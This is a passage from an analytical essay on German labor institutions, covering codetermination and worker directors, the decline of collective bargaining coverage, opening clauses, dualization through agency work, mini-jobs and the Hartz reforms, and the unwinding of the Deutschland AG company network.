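Informal participation may also matter. In a 2019 survey of European managers, about 65 percent of those without formal worker representation said that employees had moderate or great influence over working conditions. Where formal representatives existed, 45 percent of managers said the representatives had that much influence. This does not show that informal participation works better, because managers who deal with elected representatives may have a stricter idea of what counts as influence.

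The explanation based on other labor institutions is less convincing for wages. If industry agreements left worker directors nothing to win, the directors should have a larger effect where fewer companies follow such agreements. The German study found no sign of this. In industries where agreements covered an average of 42.5 percent of workers, the estimated effect on company pay levels was still close to zero.

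Informal participation and other institutions could make codetermination appear to cost firms less in Europe than it would elsewhere. In the United States, where unions are weaker and employers often resist them, the same board seats for workers might bring larger gains or more conflict.

### What would tell the readings apart

Researchers could compare codetermination rights of different strengths. If codetermination is efficient, companies should do at least as well when workers hold half the board seats as when they hold a third. If it costs firms little only because it gives workers little power, pay should rise or owners' returns should fall as workers gain real control.

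The evidence on stronger worker representation on boards is mixed. Jan Svejnar found in a 1981 study that after Germany introduced equal representation in coal and steel in 1951, wages there were about 6 percent higher than in unaffected industries. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found that workers in companies with more than 2,000 employees accepted slightly lower pay in return for better protection against layoffs.

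Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid reported in 2004 that companies above the 2,000-employee threshold had much lower stock market values. If their estimate is right, companies should have a strong reason to stay below the threshold, and it is hard to explain why they don't cluster just below it. Researchers who compare companies across this threshold also have to separate the effect of the board from everything else that changes with company size.

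Works councils could provide a better test, because an employer cannot overrule them with a casting vote when their consent is required. Recent German studies generally find higher productivity and profits, slightly higher wages and fewer departures at workplaces with councils, and an earlier study found no reduction in investment. However, most of this evidence is correlational, and workplaces where employees choose to elect a council may already have been different. The evidence on works councils is therefore weaker than the evidence on minority board seats, even though councils constrain German managers' daily decisions the most.

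Voluntary adoption would be another sign that codetermination is efficient. Jensen and Meckling took it as evidence of inefficiency that profit-seeking companies did not adopt codetermination unless the law forced them to. Its defenders reply that owners may reject an arrangement that benefits the company as a whole because they prefer a larger share of a smaller total. The law can also prevent adoption. German stock corporations founded after the 1994 cutoff cannot add worker-elected directors if they have 500 or fewer employees, even if their owners want them, and American labor law restricts similar arrangements. German limited liability companies can exceed the legal minimum but apparently seldom do.

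The largest clear gain in productivity comes from Finland, where workers received the least formal power. Jäger and Schoefer take this as a sign that exchanging information can raise productivity without shifting control over decisions. Both readings could then be partly right, because worker representatives might improve a company by telling managers what they know, while the shareholders' majority prevents them from taking much of the gain.

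Where workers hold a third of board seats, their limited authority seems the better explanation for the lack of wage effects. Boards with equal representation are harder to judge. A direct test would track decisions on which workers and owners disagree, such as whether to close a profitable plant and move production abroad. If companies with stronger worker representation close such plants just as often and as quickly as others, the extra seats probably carry little power. If they keep more plants open, dividends and company valuations would show whether this reduced owners' returns.

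## How institutions keep their form and lose their reach

The laws behind Germany's works councils, worker directors and collective agreements are still in force, but they protect a smaller share of workers than in the mid-1990s. The share fell because some employers left these institutions or never joined them, and because unions agreed to more exceptions.

In the introduction to their 2005 book *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen warned that political economists were poorly equipped to notice changes of this kind. They agreed that rich countries were not converging on a single model of capitalism, but thought that scholars who believed in stable national models tended to understate change or treat all of it as minor adjustment that kept the old system going.

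### Five ways to change without repeal

Streeck and Thelen described five kinds of gradual change, and German labor relations offer an example of each.

*Characterising institutional change* (2011) summarizes displacement as a process in which a secondary arrangement slowly takes over from the dominant one. Individual contracts and company rules have always existed alongside Germany's industry agreements, and they become the main source of employees' terms when a company leaves its agreement. Adidas left its industry agreement in autumn 2025, according to *Tarifpolitischer Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual bargaining report of the WSI, a union-linked research institute. It stayed in its employers' association but switched to a membership that does not bind it to the association's agreement, and then refused to negotiate an agreement of its own.

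Layering adds a new element to an existing institution and gradually changes how the whole institution works. Germany had no general minimum wage until 2015, because unions and employers were supposed to settle pay themselves. The government then introduced one of €8.50 an hour, which has since risen to €13.90. Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger (2026), in *Collective Bargaining in Germany*, expect these increases to move more of the pay-setting for low-wage workers out of collective bargaining.

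In drift, the rules stay the same while the world around them changes. Employees do not have to elect a works council, and in small workplaces they rarely do. In workplaces with more than 200 employees, 84 percent of people have a council or its public-sector equivalent, compared with 2 percent in workplaces with five to nine. If jobs move from large factories to small service firms, fewer people will have a council under the same law.

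Conversion is the use of an old institution for a new purpose. Industry agreements once served mainly to stop companies from competing through lower pay or longer hours, but many now also specify when a company may do so.

Exhaustion means that an institution's normal operation uses up something it depends on. German employers usually apply a collective agreement to all their staff, so workers can get the negotiated pay without joining the union. The share of employees in the main union federation fell from 29 percent in 1990 to 13 percent in 2024. Free riding cannot fully explain the decline, because workers had the same incentive in 1950, when the share was 41 percent.

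### How much is left

The IAB, a public research institute, has surveyed German workplaces about collective agreements and works councils every year since 1996. The table combines the survey results with the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's count of company boards.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees under an industry agreement | 67% (1996) | 41% (2024) |
| Employees under any collective agreement | 68% (2000) | 49% (2024) |
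| Private-sector employees with a works council* | 49% (1996) | 37% (2024) |
| Companies where workers hold half the board seats | 767 (2002) | 656 (2022) |

*In workplaces with at least five employees.

Total bargaining coverage in Germany was around 80 percent before it began to decline in the 1990s, according to Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Hohe Tarifbindung gut für Mittelschicht, Nachfrage, Resilienz und demokratische Teilhabe* (2026). It is now well below the EU average of almost 67 percent. Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025), in *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung*, attribute nearly all the decline in industry agreements to the private sector. They also found that 42 percent of employees work in places with neither a collective agreement nor a council.

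The decline seems to have paused. Official statistics put coverage at 49 percent again in 2025, according to *Tarifbindung 2025 unverändert bei 49 Prozent*, a notice from the business lobby group INSM. *Grafiken/Tabellen* (Bispinck, 2021), a regularly updated collection of bargaining data, reports that the IAB survey also found coverage and workplace representation stable in 2025.

How much these losses matter depends partly on companies that follow an industry agreement without signing it. In 2024 these companies employed 27 percent of German workers, and another 49 percent had a formal agreement, for a total of 76 percent. BDA (2026), the national employers' confederation, accordingly says that collectively agreed terms apply to more than 70 percent of jobs. Bellmann and colleagues also argue that the fall in formal coverage greatly overstates the erosion of collective bargaining.

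Many companies that follow a collective agreement voluntarily do so only in part. In the IAB's 2020 survey, only 23 percent of western German workplaces without an agreement, and 13 percent of eastern ones, matched one on all the main points for most of their staff. WSI estimates that employees without a collective agreement earn over 10 percent less than comparable employees with one, and work 53 minutes longer a week. A company that follows an agreement voluntarily can ignore the next pay rise. It is most likely to do so when competition becomes tougher, so its compliance in easier years is weak evidence that the protection would survive.

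Foreign competition explains some of the decline in coverage, but probably not most of it. Bellmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baumgarten and Lehwald, which found that German plants became more likely to leave industry agreements when they faced more competition from imports. Import competition accounted for about a fifth of the fall in manufacturing coverage between 1996 and 2008, and no single cause explains most of the rest. Much of the decline took place among small employers, which have little influence over the agreements and may find them hard to afford.

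German governments could have done more to limit the losses. They can extend a collective agreement to every company in an industry, but they rarely do, and less often than the Netherlands or Switzerland. Sweden manages without such extensions because its unions are strong enough to get most employers to negotiate, whereas German unions are now weak.

An EU directive requires countries where collective agreements cover less than 80 percent of workers to produce a plan for strengthening collective bargaining. Germany's plan was due by the end of 2025, but the government had not adopted one by late January 2026, according to WSI. Unions want the state to support collective agreements more actively. The employers' confederation, BDA, opposes any preference for companies that have them and points out that union membership has fallen to about 12 percent of employees.

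### Exceptions written into the agreement

Coverage figures also don't show changes inside the agreements, such as wider opening clauses, which let companies depart from the agreed terms. Early clauses were mostly for companies in serious trouble. In February 2004 IG Metall and the metal employers agreed on a broader one in Pforzheim. A company could ask for an exception in order to invest or become more competitive, provided this helped to keep or create jobs. The union and the employers' association had to approve each exception, so managers could not arrange one with their works council alone.

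Suppose a plant pays each worker €1,050 for a 35-hour week, or €30 an hour. It threatens to build its next product abroad. The union then accepts a 38-hour week for the same weekly pay, and the company promises to invest in the plant and dismiss nobody for three years. Labor now costs €27.63 an hour, about 8 percent less. The industry agreement still sets a 35-hour week, and the statistics still count everyone at the plant as covered by it.

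Dustmann, Fitzenberger and two co-authors argued in 2014 that flexible labor relations did more for Germany's economic recovery than the Hartz reforms, the government's changes to unemployment benefits and job placement in the early 2000s. German unions and employers' associations write their own rules, with little involvement from the state. When Eastern Europe opened up and companies could credibly threaten to move production there, the two sides loosened the rules without waiting for a majority in parliament. Labor costs then grew slowly, and German exporters became more competitive.

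Bellmann and colleagues similarly argue that opening clauses, together with flexible working hours and restrained pay, helped manufacturers recover in 2006–07 and again after the financial crisis. Dustmann and Fitzenberger co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. The timing fits this account but does not separate the effect of opening clauses from that of wage restraint or strong foreign demand. Bellmann and colleagues also acknowledge that greater flexibility contributed to wage inequality, and that real wages at the bottom fell markedly until 2010, even for workers under collective agreements.

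If the argument is right, industry bargaining survived strong competition partly because it gave companies some of what they might otherwise have quit the system to get. This also means that an unchanged institution may protect workers less than it used to.

The latest exception concerns the 35-hour week, which western German metalworkers reached in 1995 after a long campaign. IG Metall asked for a 5 percent raise in the 2026 pay round. In late November it accepted 4.3 percent and a new instrument that gives employers more freedom, according to taz's *Tarifeinigung Metall- und Elektrobranche* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Neuer Metalltarif lässt Ausnahmen von 35-Stunden-Woche zu* (2026) reports that the deal allows optional departures from the 35-hour week, and LKZ's *IG-Metall-Chefin verteidigt Öffnungsklausel im Flächentarif* (2026) says companies can use them in connection with investment.

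The union's leader, Christiane Benner, defended the clause despite mixed feelings about the settlement. The president of the metal employers' federation, Udo Dinglreiter, called it a great success in *Gesamtmetall-Präsident* (2026). The clause's effect will depend on how many companies use it. A 2025 agreement in Baden-Württemberg, for example, lets metal companies lend one another workers during a slump, with a right to return to the old job for up to six months. Bellmann and colleagues say it is still unclear how much companies will use that option.

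### How companies avoid worker directors

The law that gives workers half the supervisory board seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees turned fifty in 2026. Many companies of that size do without such a board. Böckler Impuls (2024), the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's newsletter, reports that 23.6 percent of them avoided equal representation by legal means in 2022, and another 15.9 percent simply ignored the law. The shares in 2019 were 20.5 and 12 percent. (These figures leave out organizations that the law exempts, such as media companies.)

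The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung campaigns for stronger codetermination, but its researchers worked from company accounts and commercial registers and regard their count as a minimum. Equal representation is especially rare in retail and wholesale, where only 28 percent of companies with more than 2,000 employees have it. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) estimates that its absence there affects at least 930,000 employees. The number of companies where workers hold a third of the board seats has stayed at about 1,500 since 2009.

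One legal way for a company to avoid German codetermination law is to become a European Company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*), a type of company that EU law created for businesses operating in several member states. An SE's managers instead negotiate worker representation with a body that represents the employees. If they cannot agree, fallback rules generally preserve whatever representation existed before the company became an SE.

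These rules protect workers who already have seats on the board, but they can also keep representation low as a company grows. Suppose a German company with 450 employees and no worker directors becomes an SE, then grows to 5,000 employees over ten years. An ordinary German stock corporation of that size would have to give workers half the seats, but the SE can usually continue with none, because ordinary growth does not normally reopen the negotiations. Similarly, a company that converts at 1,900 employees can keep its workers at a third of the seats. The law forbids companies to use an SE to take away workers' rights, but this is hard to prove when the workers had not yet gained those rights.

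Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) counts more than 400 SEs in Germany, about a fifth of which have over 2,000 employees in the country. Five in six of these larger SEs had no equal representation in 2022, up from four in five in 2020. That is fewer than 70 companies, whereas at least 428 large companies in total avoid or ignore equal representation, about 170 of them illegally. Closing the SE loophole would therefore leave most of the problem in place, and better enforcement might achieve more.

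EU Inc., another optional company form, which the European Commission proposed in March 2026, could give companies a further way to avoid employee board representation. German board rules apply only to companies with a German legal form, so a company registered in another member state can already employ thousands of people in Germany without giving them board seats. If representation in an EU Inc. depends on where it registers, and registering abroad becomes quick and cheap, more founders could choose a country with weaker rules before they hire anyone. Linking representation to where employees work would prevent this.

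### One direction or several

Scholars disagree about what such changes mean for the theory of varieties of capitalism. Hall and Thelen (2009), in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*, accept that institutions do not last by inertia. Companies constantly test how far they can depart from an institution's rules, and its supporters have to keep persuading or pressing others to follow them. Institutions can change when people stop following the rules, reinterpret what they require, or formally reform them.

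On this view, the institutions of a capitalist economy rarely survive without active support from some powerful employers. German employers fiercely opposed 1950s laws that strengthened workers' rights on the shop floor. But they later built their production around those rights, and most large manufacturers came to support works councils. Companies also gain less from withdrawing from industry bargaining if they still face a strong union and a works council.

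The pattern of decline in Germany is consistent with this. Collective agreements cover 74 percent of employees in workplaces with more than 200 people, but only 21 percent in those with five to nine. Yet unions are also stronger in large workplaces, and Hall and Thelen note that German employers are more likely to join an association in industries where unions are well established. The figures therefore cannot show whether large employers stay because they benefit or because they want to avoid a conflict with unions.

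Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell think that the survival of these institutions is misleading. In their 2017 book *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation*, they conclude that employers in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden have gained more freedom since the late 1970s to set pay, organize work, and hire and dismiss staff. British governments brought this about largely by dismantling collective institutions. In Germany and Sweden, the institutions mostly remained but came to give employers more freedom. The Pforzheim agreement, for example, loosened the rules without ending industry bargaining.

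*The Neoliberal Revolution in Industrial Relations*, a review of the book, presents it as a challenge to Hall and Soskice's claim that employers would help keep coordinated economies stable. According to the review, later scholars in the varieties of capitalism tradition concede that all rich economies are liberalizing, but maintain that these economies are following different paths.

Thelen developed this answer most fully in a 2014 book. She treats whether employers still coordinate with one another as a separate question from how well a country protects its weaker workers. The United States liberalized mainly by removing obligations from employers. Denmark combined easy dismissal with generous benefits and retraining. Germany kept strong coordination in manufacturing but protected workers in other sectors less well.

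Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things, and both sides can be correct. A Danish employer and an American one may both be able to dismiss a machinist at short notice, so Baccaro and Howell would see similar freedom for employers in the two countries. But Thelen considers the two systems very different because the Danish machinist can expect much more help after losing the job.

They do disagree about whether generous protection can last once employers have gained so much freedom. If that freedom weakens unions, they will find it harder to defend the benefits and training that make the Danish system acceptable to workers. Denmark's 2010 benefit cut somewhat supports this worry. Germany's minimum wage is harder to reconcile with steadily growing employer freedom, because it restricts what companies may pay. Baccaro and Howell could reply that the state stepped in only because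 collective bargaining had become too weak to protect low-paid workers.

Data on bargaining coverage partly support both sides. Germany, where agreements cover 49 percent of employees, has moved in a liberal direction, as Baccaro and Howell would expect. But Swedish agreements still cover nearly nine in ten employees, so the gap between two of the leading coordinated economies has grown much wider. Coverage in the United States is about one in ten, which puts Germany roughly halfway between Sweden and the United States.

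## Protections kept for core workers only

Germany's industry agreements and works councils survived best in large manufacturing companies. In 2008 a fitter at a big car plant could usually count on a negotiated wage, a works council and a secure job. A cook in the plant's canteen might work for a contractor and have none of these. Political scientists call the growth of such a divide dualization.

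*How We Grow More Unequal* (Emmenegger, Häusermann and colleagues, 2012) defines dualization as a political process in which policy treats insiders and outsiders differently, either creating new distinctions or deepening old ones. *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies* (Rueda, 2005) defines insiders as workers with highly protected jobs, and outsiders as people who are unemployed or hold jobs with low pay and weak rights.

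A government dualizes the labor market if it leaves permanent staff their full notice period but lets employers hire more people on temporary contracts. If it halves the notice period for all employees, it deregulates without dualizing. Dualization also differs from inequality, because pay can grow more unequal among people whose jobs are equally secure. The number of insecure workers does not measure dualization well either. Häusermann and Schwander (2012), in *Varieties of Dualization?*, found the largest shares of outsiders in both liberal and continental European countries, but the deepest divides between insiders and outsiders in continental Europe.

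### The bargain in export industries

Palier and Thelen (2010), in *Institutionalizing Dualism*, trace the process in France and Germany. During the crises of the 1970s and 1980s, large manufacturers in both countries cut their workforces, relying heavily on early retirement, and asked the remaining workers to be more productive and flexible. From the 1990s, many German works councils signed company pacts that traded concessions on hours and pay for job security. Companies also outsourced services such as cleaning and maintenance to cheaper firms.

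A plant might employ 900 production workers at €30 an hour and 100 canteen and maintenance workers at €20, all under one industry agreement. To keep an order from going abroad, it has to save €1,000 an hour. It could cut everyone's pay by about 3.4 percent, which would cost each production worker roughly €1 an hour. Or it could outsource the canteen and maintenance work to a contractor that charges €10 per worker an hour, which would save the full €1,000 without cutting production workers' pay. Managers and the production workers, who make up nine-tenths of the workforce, therefore have reason to prefer the contractor, whose staff will not vote in the plant's next works council election.

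Hall and Soskice expected alliances between employers and skilled workers to protect coordinated institutions. Palier and Thelen agree that these alliances did so, but argue that they also promoted dualization. Core workers also became less willing to fight for others. IG Metall's 2003 strike for a shorter working week in eastern Germany collapsed after works councils in the West refused to keep supporting it.

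### Agency work, mini-jobs and Hartz IV

German governments made labor outside the core cheaper and easier to use. In 1972 a company could keep agency workers, who are legally employed by the agency, for at most three months. The limit had risen to twelve months by 1997, and a reform abolished it in 2003. Around 2006 temporary staff made up almost 10 percent of the workforce at a Mercedes-Benz factory in Wörth and 29 percent at another car plant.

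A mini-job is a small part-time job on which the employee pays little or no social insurance. The employer pays a flat contribution, but the worker gets no unemployment insurance and only a trivial pension. A 2002 law raised the earnings limit to €400 a month, removed the fifteen-hour weekly limit and let people take a mini-job alongside a regular job. The number of people whose main job was a mini-job rose from about 2 million in 1991 to 4.7 million in 2005, when another 1.7 million held one as a second job. Women held nearly two-thirds of mini-jobs. Many of these women already had health insurance through their husbands, and a mini-job could leave them with more take-home pay than regular part-time work.

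Manufacturing unions disliked cheap mini-jobs but stood to gain from a 1999 reform that replaced a tax on these jobs with employer contributions to the social insurance funds. A Social Democratic spokesman expected the change to bring in DM10 billion and prevent higher contributions on standard jobs. Palier and Thelen report that neither the metalworkers' nor the chemical workers' union submitted a position paper on the final bill.

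The changes to agency work and mini-jobs in 2002 and 2003 were part of the Hartz reforms, four laws named after Peter Hartz, the Volkswagen executive who led the commission that proposed them. Before the last law, Hartz IV, took effect in 2005, people who had used up their unemployment insurance could move to unemployment assistance, which still depended on their former pay. Hartz IV replaced this assistance with a flat-rate, means-tested benefit. Under the old system, a single machinist with take-home pay of €2,000 a month could have received 53 percent of it, or €1,060. The new benefit was €347 a month in 2007, plus reasonable housing costs. The government also cut the maximum duration of unemployment insurance from 32 months to 18 for older workers, and to 12 months for others.

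The reform was more selective than its benefit cuts alone suggest. Palier and Thelen point out that it also moved the cost of supporting many outsiders from the insurance funds to taxpayers. Contributions for regular workers and their employers fell from 6.5 percent of pay to 3.3 percent by 2008. In December 2007 the government again lengthened insurance benefits for older workers, to as much as two years for those aged 58 and over. These changes favored people with long careers in standard jobs, although about a third of recipients of the old social assistance also gained from Hartz IV.

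France followed a similar path. Temporary, part-time and agency jobs rose from 3 percent of employment in 1970 to over 25 percent in 2007. French unions defended permanent staff against easier dismissal but tacitly accepted looser rules on temporary work. Yet poverty and inequality stayed fairly stable in France while they grew in Germany. France had a high minimum wage and a tax-financed minimum income, which 1.13 million people received in March 2009. Its unions were weaker than Germany's, so the difference suggests that state support for outsiders matters more than union strength.

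### Whether social democrats favored insiders

Rueda blames the electoral strategy of social democratic parties. Their core voters are insiders, who want strong job protection. Insiders have less reason to support training or benefits for the unemployed, because their taxes would fund these programs and the people helped might then compete with them for jobs. Rueda therefore expects left-wing governments to strengthen job protection without spending more on labor market programs.

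Rueda tested this with data on 16 rich countries from 1973 to 1995. A change from a right-wing to a left-wing government was associated with an immediate rise of about 0.15 months in severance pay for a manual worker with ten years' service. The main models showed no clear link between the party in power and spending on unemployment benefits or on programs such as training.

Rueda estimates the long-run effect on severance pay at 4.1 months, but this figure is fragile. It equals 0.148/(1 − 0.964), where 0.964 is the estimated share of one year's severance pay that carries over to the next. If the share were 0.90, well within the margin of error, the long-run effect would be only 1.5 months. The effect also disappeared when Rueda classified parties by their manifestos.

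Rueda also assumes that outsiders matter less at elections. Bürgisser and Kurer reject this in *Inert and Insignificant?*, reporting that in some countries outsiders have entirely caught up with insiders in electoral relevance. Palier and Thelen also object, arguing that dualization is weaker in the Nordic countries, where social democrats have been strongest, so these parties may be part of the solution.

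### Why Denmark protected outsiders better

In the early 1960s the Danish and German public sectors were similar in size, but Denmark's then grew much faster. Martin and Thelen argue in *The State and Coordinated Capitalism* (2007) that this helps explain why the two countries later treated outsiders so differently.

| | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Public employees as a share of the working-age population, 1960 | 7.5% | 5.6% |
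| The same, 1995 | 22% | 9.8% |
| Unemployment rate, 2006 | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Danish municipalities employed many people and expected to have to find jobs for the long-term unemployed, so they had a direct interest in training these people and persuading private companies to hire some of them. Local governments experimented with training and work programs before national politicians took up the idea. Reforms in the 1990s limited how long people could receive benefits without taking part in a program, but also gave the long-term unemployed a right to training that suited them. When private employers hired them for a limited period, the state paid about half their wages.

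Unions and employers' associations sat on the commissions that prepared these reforms. They had reason to cooperate because the government could act without them. In 1998 parliament ended a large strike after ten days and imposed a settlement. Both sides resented this, and to protect their independence they agreed in 1999 on common rules for future bargaining.

The German government had less leverage, since the constitution protects collective bargaining from this kind of intervention. Talks with unions and employers about a joint reform failed repeatedly. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder then appointed the Hartz commission, whose 21 members included two union representatives and one from organized business. German municipalities, short of money, were cutting staff and contracting out services such as bus lines. They had little reason to train people they did not expect to employ.

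The theory is plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot show how much the public sector mattered. Germany also had to absorb the East, where unemployment was much higher, and Danish insiders had less job protection to defend under flexicurity. Martin and Thelen find a correlation of 0.64 between the size of a country's public sector and the strength of its national coordination. But they measure coordination partly by union membership, which a large public sector raises directly, so some correlation would appear even if governments did nothing to bring unions and employers together.

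The Nordic countries also have divides between insiders and outsiders. Stockholm University's *The dualization of social rights in Sweden and beyond* describes Swedish out-of-work benefits as disproportionately favorable to insiders.

### The minimum wage and a partial reversal

Germany's food and restaurant workers' union had called for a legal minimum wage since the late 1990s, and by 2004 the main service union, ver.di, supported one too. Manufacturing unions sided with the employers' associations against it because they feared it would interfere with collective bargaining and pull down pay in their own industries. The national union confederation adopted the demand in 2006, and a coalition that included the Social Democrats passed the law in 2014. Rueda's argument leaves some room for this, since he suggested that social democrats might turn toward outsiders if unions weakened or the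 number of outsiders grew large enough.

The minimum wage reduced low pay, though not immediately. Low-wage jobs, which pay less than two-thirds of the median hourly wage, had grown from under a fifth of all jobs in the mid-1990s to almost a quarter around 2010. Much of this growth came before Hartz IV, so the reform cannot have caused all of it. In official statistics, which use a different survey, the share fell from 21 percent in April 2014 to 16 percent in April 2024. The initial minimum of €8.50 was below the low-wage threshold of about €10, so it could raise a cook's pay while the job remained low-wage. Much of the fall came after the government raised the minimum to €12 in October 2022.

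Other parts of the second labor market changed less. About 4 million people still have a mini-job as their main job. The number who have one as a second job has roughly doubled since 2005, to more than 3 million. The earnings limit for mini-jobs now rises with the minimum wage and reached €603 a month in 2026.

A 2017 law reintroduced a limit on agency assignments, set at 18 months, and required equal pay after nine months, but it lets collective agreements set different terms. IG Metall and the metal employers used this exception to allow assignments of up to 48 months. Later governments renamed the Hartz IV benefit and changed its conditions, but none restored the earnings-related assistance it had replaced.

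### Did insiders lose as well?

Busemeyer and Kemmerling (2019), in *Dualization, stratification, liberalization, or what?*, think scholars have stretched the concept of dualization too far. If workers' fortunes are diverging, risks should rise for outsiders and fall for insiders, at least in relative terms. But insiders opposed the Hartz reforms at least as strongly as outsiders did, because they feared losing their own jobs one day. Core workers also gave up some pay and convenience in the company pacts.

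Sorting workers into two groups is too simple. *The social configuration of labour market divides* finds five distinct groups in German, Belgian and Italian data from 2015. Busemeyer and Kemmerling would reserve the term "dualization" for policies that treat workers differently, which they see as part of a wider liberalization. In their view, unions and social democrats defended their own members first because they could not defend everyone, without setting out to harm outsiders.

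Job security is worth separating from pay and benefits, because many German insiders gained job security even though insiders lost some pay and benefits. In the mid-1980s, 23 percent of employees under a collective agreement had extra safeguards against dismissal, usually because of age or long service. About twenty years later, the share was 56 percent.

### Would outsiders have had jobs otherwise?

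Defenders of the reforms can answer that a poorly paid job is better than none. German unemployment fell from 11.7 percent in 2005 to 5.0 percent in 2019, by the national measure. Women's participation in the labor market rose by 8 percentage points between 1995 and 2007, and some women entered it through insecure jobs. Temporary contracts sometimes led to permanent ones, but mini-jobs generally did not.

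Economists disagree about how much of the fall in unemployment the reforms caused. Their estimates for the benefit cuts alone range from almost nothing to nearly 3 percentage points. The minimum wage offers a partial test, because jobs that could exist only at very low pay should have disappeared when it took effect. Christian Dustmann and four co-authors found in 2022 that it had raised low-paid workers' wages without reducing their employment, and that some workers had moved to better-paying companies.

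Employers could probably have paid many of these workers more, at least by 2015. But the labor market was much weaker in 2003, and the same minimum wage might have reduced employment then. Denmark's record suggests that low unemployment did not require such a sharp divide, although Denmark relied on levels of public employment and spending that Germany did not have.

### Survival for whom

The share of workers covered by collective agreements can fall while the share with a particular protection rises. In the mid-1980s, agreements covered about 80 percent of German employees, and 23 percent of those covered had extra safeguards against dismissal, or roughly 18 percent of all employees. If the later figure of 56 percent of covered employees still held in 2024, when coverage was 49 percent, about 27 percent of all employees would have had these safeguards.

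Industry agreements also used to benefit people outside the core. Palier and Thelen describe how large manufacturers once set the standard for pay and conditions in the rest of the economy. An agreement no longer does this if it protects core workers, such as fitters, but has stopped raising pay for others, such as cooks.

The German case counts only partly against the convergence thesis. Exporters kept strong protections for their core workers partly by buying cheaper and more flexible labor from outside. Their success shows that a company can protect some of its workforce and still compete, but not that it could have afforded the same terms for everyone whose work it used. Denmark is better evidence that a trading economy can also protect workers outside the core, though taxpayers rather than employers bear much of the cost.

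## Shareholder value and the end of Germany's company network

Hall and Soskice thought that large German companies could promise secure jobs partly because their investors accepted low profits in bad years. Many of these investors were banks and insurers in a dense network of German companies. The network dissolved between the mid-1990s and 2010, while works councils and worker directors remained in German law. Germany therefore offers a rare chance to see how coordinated labor relations fare without the kind of finance thought to support them.

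### How the network worked

Germans nicknamed the network *Deutschland AG*, or Germany Inc. Its members owned shares in one another and had directors in common. Höpner and Krempel (2004), in *The Politics of the German Company Network*, found that in 1996 shareholdings linked 60 of the 100 largest companies in a single network. According to Beyer (2013), shared directors connected more than 90 percent of the 616 largest companies in 1992, directly or through intermediaries.

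Financial companies were at the center of the network. Deutsche Bank and the insurer Allianz owned shares in each other, and both owned shares in industrial companies. Outside energy and heavy industry, the largest industrial companies seldom owned shares in one another. A big bank could be a company's lender and shareholder and also have a seat on its supervisory board. It also voted on behalf of small shareholders who kept their shares in its custody, so it often had more influence than its own shares alone would have given it.

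The banks had acquired some of these holdings almost by accident. From the 1880s they kept shares they could not sell to the public and accepted shares from companies that could not repay their loans. In the 1950s the tax system encouraged them to keep large stakes, because dividends on a stake of more than 25 percent were tax-free, while a bank that sold such a stake paid heavy tax on the gain.

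Windolf (2014), in *The Corporate Network in Germany 1896*, explains that banks making long-term loans to industry shared the risk of the business, and a board seat let them monitor how managers handled it. The largest banks also had money in so many industries that a crisis in any of them could hurt the bank, so they had a reason to rescue troubled companies. Semenova (2018) argues that companies in this environment could follow long-term strategies and concentrate on high-quality goods.

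Retained profits were a more important source of finance for German industry than bank loans or new shares in every period that Höpner and Krempel examined. Undemanding shareholders may have mattered as much as patient lenders, because they let companies keep their profits instead of paying them out as dividends.

The network also made hostile takeovers difficult. In the mid-1970s, when investors from oil-producing countries were buying stakes in German industry, Deutsche Bank bought enough shares to own 57.5 percent of Mercedes-Benz for a time. In the early 1990s it bought more shares in the tire maker Continental to help its managers fight off the Italian company Pirelli.

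### Why the banks withdrew

Rivalry between financial companies had been weakening the network since the 1970s. In 1974 Dresdner Bank helped the Quandt family sell its Mercedes-Benz shares to investors from Kuwait, and both government and opposition condemned the bank. When Deutsche Bank announced in 1988 that it would start selling life insurance, the head of Allianz left the bank's advisory circle. Each bank had less reason to pay for rescues once it could no longer count on the others to do the same.

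Industrial holdings also became less rewarding. Studies that Höpner and Krempel cite found that companies with bank owners were more profitable in the early 1970s but had lost this advantage by 1985.

The largest banks then turned to investment banking, where they earn fees by arranging mergers and share issues. Their old ties to German companies got in the way. A bank that owned part of a carmaker and sat on its board would struggle to win work from other carmakers, and it could hardly promote takeovers while protecting German companies from them. When the steelmaker Krupp made a hostile bid for its rival Thyssen in 1997, Deutsche Bank used its seat on Thyssen's supervisory board to help Krupp.

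Windolf points out that from the 1990s banks could also manage the risk of lending by selling their loans to other investors or buying insurance against default. A bank that had passed on the risk no longer needed a director on the borrower's board.

### Mannesmann and the tax on share sales

Mannesmann began in 1890 as a maker of steel tubes, with Deutsche Bank among its founders. In the 1970s it adopted unequal voting rights to keep unwelcome investors from gaining control. A 1998 reform of company law abolished such rules. By then Mannesmann had become a large mobile phone operator. In 2000 its British competitor Vodafone acquired it in what was then the largest hostile takeover in history. According to Windolf, German business took this as a sign that solidarity within the network was over.

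Selling shares was still expensive for banks because their gains were taxed. Suppose a bank had bought shares for €100 million that were now worth €1 billion and returned 5 percent a year, or €50 million. The tax could be as high as 50 percent, so selling could cost the bank €450 million of its €900 million gain. It would then have to earn about 9.1 percent a year on the remaining €550 million to match its old income. Without the tax, any investment that returned more than 5 percent would increase its income.

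Gerhard Schröder's government abolished this tax for companies that sold shares in other companies, with effect from 2002. Höpner and Krempel think the tax had preserved the network for longer than the leading banks wanted. As early as 1979, when a government commission proposed that no bank should own more than 25 percent of an industrial company, Deutsche Bank's Alfred Herrhausen said this limit would not be excessive.

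Foreign and institutional investors had meanwhile become more important. Foreign ownership of Veba, a large energy group, rose from 23 percent in 1986 to 43 percent in 1991. Institutional investors' holdings in Germany grew from $66.5 billion in 1992 to about $285 billion in 1997, although rising share prices must account for some of the increase. Windolf reports that by the early 2010s, investment, pension and hedge funds held most of the shares in many large companies.

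### Why labor's allies favored the reform

A Social Democratic chancellor gave the banks this tax exemption, and the conservative opposition attacked it as a gift to them. Edmund Stoiber, the conservative candidate in 2002, promised to bring the tax back.

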